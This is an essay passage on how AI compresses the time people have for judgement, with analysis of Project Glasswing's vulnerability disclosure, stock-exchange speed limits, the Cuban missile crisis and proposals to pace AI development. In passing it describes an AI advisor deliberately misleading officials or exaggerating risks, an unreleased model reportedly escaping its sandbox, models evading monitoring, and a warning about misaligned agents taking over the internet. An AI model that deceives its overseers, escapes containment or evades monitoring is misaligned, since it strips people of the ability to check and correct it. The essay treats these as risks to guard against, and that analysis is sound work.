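Bengio and colleagues propose training the Scientist AI on an objective that does not depend on its effects in the real world, and asking it about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. Its forecast would then not depend on how officials responded, so the AI would gain nothing by frightening them. But officials usually want to know what will happen in the world where they do act. They could get more useful information by asking for separate estimates of what would follow from offering a truce, mobilising or waiting, though the result would still depend on which courses of action they thought to ask about.

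Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a second copy of the system to withhold a prediction if releasing it would influence events unethically, for example by swaying an election. Such a filter could stop an alarming forecast from starting a war. It would also keep some forecasts from officials, so they would need a record of every question left unanswered and someone outside the government's crisis team to review that record.

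## Project Glasswing and the use of AI to gain time

A proof checker helps people judge an AI system's work before a window closes. AI might also keep the window open longer, so that people have less need to hand over their judgment. Anthropic tried something of this kind in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. The company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic withheld it from the public. It gave the model to selected organisations instead, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The project tests premise 1, that windows are short.

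### Subtracting the repair time

Whether a head start is long enough depends on a subtraction:

time gained = date attackers obtain the ability − date defenders obtain it − time repairs take

Suppose that defenders get a model on 1 April and attackers get an equivalent on 1 October, 183 days later. If repairs take 120 days, defenders finish 63 days before attackers get their model. If repairs take 240 days, attackers have 57 days to exploit unfixed flaws. The head start still helps in that case, because attackers would have had all 240 days if both sides had obtained the model at the same time.

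Repair includes confirming that a flaw is real, writing a patch and getting users to install it. When there are many flaws, most of the repair time may be spent waiting. If the volunteers who maintain a program can fix ten flaws a week and a model reports 400, they finish the last repair after 280 days, which is 97 days too late in this example. Using a model to find more flaws lengthens the queue without giving the volunteers more time.

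### What the partners found and fixed

On 7 April, Anthropic released the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

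By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from that update and from a copy of the project's dashboard that Openwall (2026) posted. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The later counts include flaws found by other Claude models.

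| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November. The true backlog is probably smaller, since Anthropic does not hear of every patch, some reports are false alarms and some flaws are too minor to fix. But several maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

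The people who check the AI's findings are also a bottleneck, and Anthropic says their review is the step that limits the rate of reporting. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws by November and confirmed 94 per cent of them. The AI's speed left tens of thousands of findings waiting for review, but it did not lead people in this part of the project to accept them unchecked. Anthropic also sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at their request, which left the checking to people who were already overloaded.

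Repairs went much faster where companies could fix their own code. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source reports.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the project's records in September and found other problems, which he describes in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. VulnCheck sells a competing way of deciding which flaws matter, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own data. Overrated flaws waste time, because maintainers may fix them before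 more dangerous ones.

### How long the head start was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits known flaws. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps.

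The gap to the nearest competitor was smaller. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as powerful as Mythos. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, and that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos or tests too easy to separate the two. Epoch estimates that GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead of trend and roughly four months behind Mythos.

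Anthropic itself ended the restriction on 9 June, 63 days after the launch, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so attackers did not automatically gain the full ability that day. How much time defenders had to make repairs depended on those safeguards. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and the software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch to publish details, so that users can install it. As a rough estimate, a flaw reported on the first day would therefore take 59 days to repair. If the safeguards had failed at once, defenders would have had four days to spare for that flaw, and none for flaws reported a week later. If attackers had needed the full seven months, the margin for the first flaw would have been about five months.

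It is less clear that defenders had a head start in finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws on record among 21 notable organisations rose to 262 per cent above its 2025 level, but spending on finding them had risen too. Epoch AI cites a startup's claim that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details.

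If older models could have found most of these flaws, attackers could already find them too, and much of the benefit came from money and attention rather than from restricting access to the model. The model's greater skill at exploiting flaws still helped defenders, because a working exploit shows that a flaw is real. People can confirm this by running the exploit, without following the AI's reasoning, much as Lean's kernel can check a proof that nobody has read.

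### Two months of secrecy and four days too few

A later case, from a similar OpenAI programme, has clearer dates. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70 per cent of websites. Krazit (2026) recounts in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies involved tried to keep the flaws quiet until patches were ready on 21 October, but the effort failed at the end. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

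According to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, and mass activity began soon after the patches came out. The time gained was therefore −4 days for a website that installed the patch immediately and −18 days for one that took two weeks. Attackers compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government (Corvin, 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*). In November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete fix for the original flaw (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

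Two months of secret work still left defenders with far less to do than if attackers had struck in August. However, what defenders do may affect when attackers learn of a flaw. Each extra person who helps with a repair could leak the flaw, and a published patch shows attackers where to look. Publishing a patch is riskier when attackers have AI that can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

### The November outages

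Repairs can also cause new failures. On 17 November the internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) began to fail, and the disruption lasted three days. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patches to PHP and said some systems had failed to restart properly. Sources told Matishak that intelligence work on the Middle East had not suffered. An earlier report, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), adds that nobody had said publicly whether AI or people found the flaw that prompted the patching. Clayton also did not say that the agency had cut its testing short, so haste is a plausible cause but has not been established.

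The other outages that month provide little evidence about Glasswing. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) describes failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, and a network fault that grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government said it had "zero" indication that the failures were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer.

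### Longer preparation, shorter repair cycles

Glasswing gave defenders more time to prepare before attackers had similar tools, but it also shortened the time for preparing and testing patches. Anthropic now advises developers to release patches sooner and organisations to spend less time testing them before installation. Epoch AI likewise expects that wide access to such models would require much faster patching.

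The pace has risen for the people who install the patches. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. If a hospital's technicians have 80 hours a month for testing, they can spend eight hours on each of ten patches but only 96 minutes on each of fifty. The hospital could hire more staff, leave known flaws open for longer or let an AI system do the testing. The last option would be quick and cheap, but it would be a step into the delegation trap.

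Much of this pressure would have come anyway once several companies had such models, and without Glasswing fewer flaws would have been fixed by then. The project therefore probably gained time overall, though mostly for large companies that could repair their own code. Volunteer maintainers got a longer queue of flaws to fix.

### Codes broken before and after deployment

A flaw takes almost no time to repair if nobody uses the product yet. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Halving the key strength of a 128-bit scheme cuts the number of steps an attack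 needs from about 2^128 to about 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. No bank or government had to replace anything, so Anthropic could publish the method at once.

Cryptography already in use is a much harder case. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

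A company that finishes at the end of June 2027 will have needed almost seven months from the announcement. Secrecy gains enough time only if nobody else finds a usable attack before then. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could, and others now know from the announcement that there is something to look for. If the weaknesses turn out to affect the kind of encryption used on messages that an attacker has already recorded, replacement also cannot protect those messages.

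Withholding the methods also means most people must trust the companies' assurances. Britain's cybersecurity agency reduced that problem by confirming that the discovery is new and valid, The Record reported. A few outside experts with full access can check a secret claim for everyone else, as long as the public has reason to trust the experts.

### Warning, preparation and negotiation

Governments could also gain time without restricting a model. Suppose a rival AI system needs 12 hours to prepare an attack. If officials notice after 10 hours and 48 minutes, they have 72 minutes left to respond. If an AI monitor detects the suspicious traffic after two hours, officials have ten hours. The monitor does part of the analysis, but people can use the extra time to check its warning against original records, so they need not defer to it.

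Early warnings bring false alarms, however. A monitor that watches 500 networks and raises a false alarm about each one every 100 days on average would produce five a day. Officials would have little time for anything else if they investigated them all, and might ignore a real warning if they got used to dismissing them. An ordinary program could remove many of the false alarms by checking each warning against a second set of sensors.

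AI can speed up preparation and give officials more time to deliberate without recommending anything. In the 72-minute window, officials had 36 minutes to judge the advice. If engineers used AI beforehand to prepare and test the necessary network commands, execution might take 5 minutes instead of 30, leaving 61 minutes for judgment. AI could also translate messages and assemble the original evidence while officials discussed what they wanted.

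Forecasts can help people decide how much time to allow for repairs, but Epoch AI's interval shows how uncertain they are. If repairs take 120 days, a lead of three months leaves defenders about a month short, while a lead of 13 months gives them about nine months to spare. Officials would be safer planning for the shorter lead.

Negotiation tools could do more, because an agreement can lengthen the window. An AI system could compare hundreds of draft truces with each side's stated limits and find the few that both might accept. A 30-day truce reached this way would give officials a month instead of 72 minutes. They would still need to read the final text and look for terms the system had left out, because selecting the drafts gives it agenda control.

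### Who spends the time that AI saves

Competitors may use any time they save to go faster. Maven's users used much of the time it saved to handle more targets with fewer staff, and AI developers have a similar incentive. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic wrote that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months. Two months later it released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as modestly better at cyberattacks than Mythos Preview. If a new generation of models arrives every six months and each creates eight months of repair work, defenders fall two months further behind with each generation.

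Software defenders have an advantage that soldiers in a race for speed lack, because a repaired flaw usually stays repaired. Anthropic expects the present difficulty to be temporary, since developers will eventually use such models to catch flaws before releasing their programs. The single finding in curl is consistent with this expectation, as years of checking had left little to find. But developers also write new code, and AI helps them write more of it. A company that paused alone to let repairs catch up would fall behind its competitors, which is one argument for rules that slow all of them.

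The company with the lead decides how to use it. Anthropic chose the partners, set the pace of disclosure and decided when to end the restriction, though it was in discussions with the US government. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 only 18 days later. The new safeguards may have justified that decision, but the maintainers with thousands of open reports had no part in it. A less cautious company could have used the same lead to attack its rivals, or sold access to whoever paid most.

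Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be best suited to such work in the medium term. That body could base the length of a restriction on the progress of repairs and ask maintainers how many reports they can handle. In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised access to its cyber models into three tiers, and it still decides which security professionals qualify for each.

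## Stock exchange speed limits and the choice to let a fast chance pass

A stock exchange can slow every competitor at once, which an AI company cannot do by pausing on its own. People on trading floors handled most trades until the 1990s, but computers now handle them far faster than anyone can follow, so trading shows what rules can achieve after machines have become faster than people.

### Races for stale prices

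Suppose a firm offers to sell a share in London for £10.00. A related price then jumps in Chicago, and the share is now worth £10.02. Other firms race to buy at the old price while the seller races to cancel. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so only the first succeeds. A seller racing nine equally fast rivals loses nine times out of ten. Sellers recover these losses by charging all investors slightly more.

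*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) measured these races using messages sent to and from the London Stock Exchange. Unlike ordinary market data, the messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they also show the losers. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* puts the sample at 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

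The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than a rival's, but the exchange's computers happened to process it first. The average race was worth about £2. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

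At £2 a race, 537 races a day in each of 100 shares are worth about £107,000 a day, or £27 million in a year of 250 trading days. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, and that eliminating them would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 per cent.

A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, 20,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond lead. Trading firms have therefore delegated execution completely, but their managers have not obviously lost control. The managers choose the strategies and limits beforehand, and a mistake in a £2 race costs little. Firms also use the programs so often that they soon learn whether a program works, as people do with a route planner.

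### Auctions and a coil of cable

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed removing the reward for speed. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval and then match them in one auction at a single price. The 2013 draft suggested an auction every second, and the published version suggested one every tenth of a second. With the shorter interval, a lead of 10 microseconds matters only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of the interval. Firms that want the same offer at an outdated price also have to bid against each other, so the seller gets something close to the new price.

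Investors would lose little by waiting. Budish and colleagues found that some prices move together over periods long enough for a person to notice, but not over tiny fractions of a second, so movements that brief are a poor guide to value. Even so, exchanges have been slow to adopt the idea. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every five seconds for years, but switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

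The American exchange IEX, which opened as a full exchange in 2016, uses a delay instead. Every incoming order passes through about 61 kilometres of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. This gives IEX time to see new prices on other exchanges and update customers' orders linked to those prices before a faster trader can trade against them. Messages still arrive in the same sequence.

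The evidence on delays is mixed. Edwin Hu, an economist at the US securities regulator, found in 2018 that trading costs fell and prices became more efficient after IEX became an exchange. But IEX handles only a few per cent of US share trading, so races continue elsewhere. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015 but exempted some orders. Haoming Chen and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) that the exempt traders gained while trading conditions across the wider market got worse.

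Bad weather provided a cleaner test, because rain and snow sometimes disrupt the microwave links that carry prices between Chicago and New York, which temporarily removes the fastest firms' lead. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (2020) that trading costs fell during these disruptions. Slowing the fastest competitors can therefore benefit everyone else, but a rule that slows only some of them may move the advantage to the rest.

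### The five-second pause

Batch auctions and delay cables still leave trading decisions to machines, because the delays are too short for a person to think. Trading halts can last long enough for people to step in, and the best-known argument for them is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to the US regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program set the pace of sales by recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms then passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and caused the program to sell faster.

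Prices fell steeply for several minutes. At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the contract's price began to recover. Five seconds was hardly long enough for people to think through what to do, but the pause interrupted the cycle of programs reacting to one another.

Individual shares fared worse than the futures contract, where a pause imposed on everyone had helped to end the fall. No common halt covered the shares. Many firms' systems stopped trading automatically so that staff could check whether the prices were real. This was sensible for each firm, but it left very few buyers, which deepened the fall, and some shares changed hands for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

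US regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares and revised the halts that cover the whole market. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index now stops trading for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020. Halts can backfire if traders expect them. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 per cent fall and ended trading for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors apparently hurried to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities suspended the rule.

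### What made slowing possible

Exchanges could slow trading because one operator runs each market and every order passes through its computers. The operator can delay an order without the trader's consent and fine or exclude firms that break the rules. An investor who waits a tenth of a second to buy a share loses almost nothing. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, but nobody can undo an attack that has disabled a rival AI system.

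Even under these conditions, slowing trading was difficult. The US share market has 16 exchanges and more than 50 other trading venues, according to Aquilina and colleagues, so a slow exchange risks losing business to faster ones. Regulators also rejected some delays. In 2020 the US securities regulator blocked a plan by the exchange Cboe EDGA to delay only the orders that take up other traders' offers, partly because the exchange had not shown that treating those orders differently was fair.

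Competing AI systems have no common operator. The nearest equivalents are the companies that own large data centres and the few that make advanced chips, since every competitor needs computing power. These companies could hold back all the competitors only if they agreed on when to restrict supply, or if governments told them to.

### Thirteen days in October 1962

President Kennedy took time to deliberate during the Cuban missile crisis, although no one could slow the Soviet Union down the way an exchange operator can slow traders. On 16 October 1962 he learned that American aircraft had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Recordings of that day's meetings show that he and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike before the missiles were ready to fire. They deliberated in secret for several more days and settled on a naval blockade, which Kennedy announced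 on 22 October. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

Waiting gave Soviet crews time to keep working, and by 27 October US intelligence judged that all 24 launchers for medium-range missiles were operational. By then, an air strike would have been more likely to provoke a nuclear launch. The delay also left more time for accidents. On the same day, a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft and killed its pilot.

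The extra days gave the advisers time to find faults in their first plan. The air force told Kennedy that even a large strike might not destroy every missile. The blockade also left Khrushchev a way to retreat, and Kennedy could still order a strike if it failed. Decades later, historians learned that there were about 42,000 Soviet troops on the island, several times the American estimate, along with short-range nuclear weapons that could have been used against an invasion. The advisers did not know this when they made their first plan, and even a successful strike might have led to nuclear war.

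One fortunate outcome doesn't prove that waiting is wise. Kennedy could deliberate partly because the Soviet government did not know that he had found the missiles. A rival AI system might detect within minutes that officials had discovered its preparations. The blockade does show that officials may have a better option than striking or waiting, such as a limited step they can reverse.

### How confident people need to be before acting

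The choice between acting and waiting can be written as a simple calculation. Suppose that acting gains 10 if the AI advisor's analysis is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, while waiting gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the analysis is right, acting is worth

10p − 100(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 100/110, or about 91 per cent. At 80 per cent confidence, acting loses 12 on average. A milder step that gains 3 if the analysis is right and loses 5 if it is wrong, as a blockade might, gains 1.4 on average at the same confidence.

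Waiting usually does some harm, and how far that harm lowers the threshold for acting depends on whether it occurs even if the advisor is wrong. A government that keeps its forces on alert pays for this whether or not the analysis is right. If the danger is an attack that the advisor predicts, waiting does harm only if the prediction is right.

| Cost of waiting | Confidence needed if the cost is certain | Confidence needed if the cost arises only when the analysis is right |
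|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 10 | 82 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 50 | 45 per cent | 62.5 per cent |
| 100 | 0 per cent | 48 per cent |

Officials who confuse the two cases could act far too readily. If waiting causes a loss of 100 whether or not the warning is true, acting can hardly be worse. But if waiting causes that loss only when the warning is true, they should still wait unless the warning is at least about as likely to be true as false.

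The rule protects independent judgment only if the numbers come from somewhere other than the advisor. Suppose the advisor reports 95 per cent confidence. Taken at face value, acting gains 4.5 on average when waiting is free. If the advisor is right only 80 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent, acting loses 12. Officials would need a perfect record in about 32 similar cases before they could be reasonably sure that its true success rate was above 91 per cent. (If the true rate were exactly 91 per cent, such a record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.)

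Doubts about alignment limit how far officials can rely on an advisor's stated confidence. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the advisor is deliberately giving them a wrong analysis. Even if it claims to be certain, they can be at most 90 per cent confident that it is right, which is just below the threshold. A misaligned advisor could also exaggerate what would be lost by waiting, and officials who checked only its confidence figure would miss this. They should set the values for this loss and for the other gains and losses themselves before a crisis, and ask the advisor only for evidence.

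### Leaving the chance to a less careful rival

The obvious objection to restraint is that somebody else will take the chance. Suppose five governments each have an AI advisor that wrongly recommends a dangerous intervention 10 per cent of the time, and that the mistakes are independent. If all five follow their advisors, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent

If one government refuses to act, the overall risk falls only to 34 per cent. That government gives up its own opportunities and still bears most of the risk. If the advisors tend to make the same mistakes, the overall risk is lower, but one refusal reduces it by even less. The same pressure leads AI developers to consider deferring to their systems when a rival is close behind.

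An agreement among all five would remove the risk from this source, provided they kept it. It could cover only certain fast actions, such as by requiring them to leave some networks alone or to wait a fixed number of hours before any step they could not reverse. An exchange's halt works similarly, since a trader gives up less by stopping when everyone else has to stop too.

Verification makes such an agreement easier to keep. If a government would gain 20 from a breach and lose 50 if caught, it benefits on average from breaking the agreement as long as the chance of detection is below 40 per cent. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every breach, but they must be likely enough to catch one, and the other parties must be willing to impose the penalty. Meters, independent sensors and the time that defenders can gain from a head start would all help.

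A government also loses less by holding back when similar chances recur. If it lets one pass, it can note what its advisor predicted, see what the rival did, and gradually build the record of 32 cases. It would learn whether an attack was coming, although not how its intervention would have turned out. Rivals can also respond to a breach in one round by withdrawing cooperation in the next. But if one competitor could win permanently, there may be no later round in which to use what people learned, and the objection still mostly holds.

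### Proposals to slow AI by agreement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

OpenAI slowed down alone for a time. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that within weeks its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a coordinated pause with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult.

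*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a more detailed plan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without halting training altogether. Outside evaluators would first work inside each company with access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he also recognizes that delay can do harm, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

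*AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, by White, reported that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and the early results show how hard verification can be. In November the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Inspectors could partly avoid this conflict by reporting only whether a company had stayed within a limit, if the companies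 could agree on what to measure.

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one such measure, in which companies would agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before the second, in which it learns from rewards. Lower loss generally means a more capable model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki explaining that he published OpenAI's own figures despite what they revealed to competitors.

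Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but says that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, summarises them:

- Loss does not capture what a model learns in the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a general measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
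- A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable.
- A limit on the first stage would push companies to do more of the second, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also cites Anthropic's response that companies could use a pause to find better ways to train, then move faster when it ended. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, explain that companies could game the measure with, for example, a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than none, ideally as part of a wider set of rules.

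Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two matter most for the delegation trap because they affect whether people can still oversee the work, but they are harder to measure than an order's arrival time at an exchange. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a start by reporting how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how it divides its computing power.

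Governments have moved more slowly. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good. None of these is a speed limit, though the first three would help to enforce one. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

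Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If G20 leaders signed the compact at the end of 2027, they would be signing it at least three months after that period ended.
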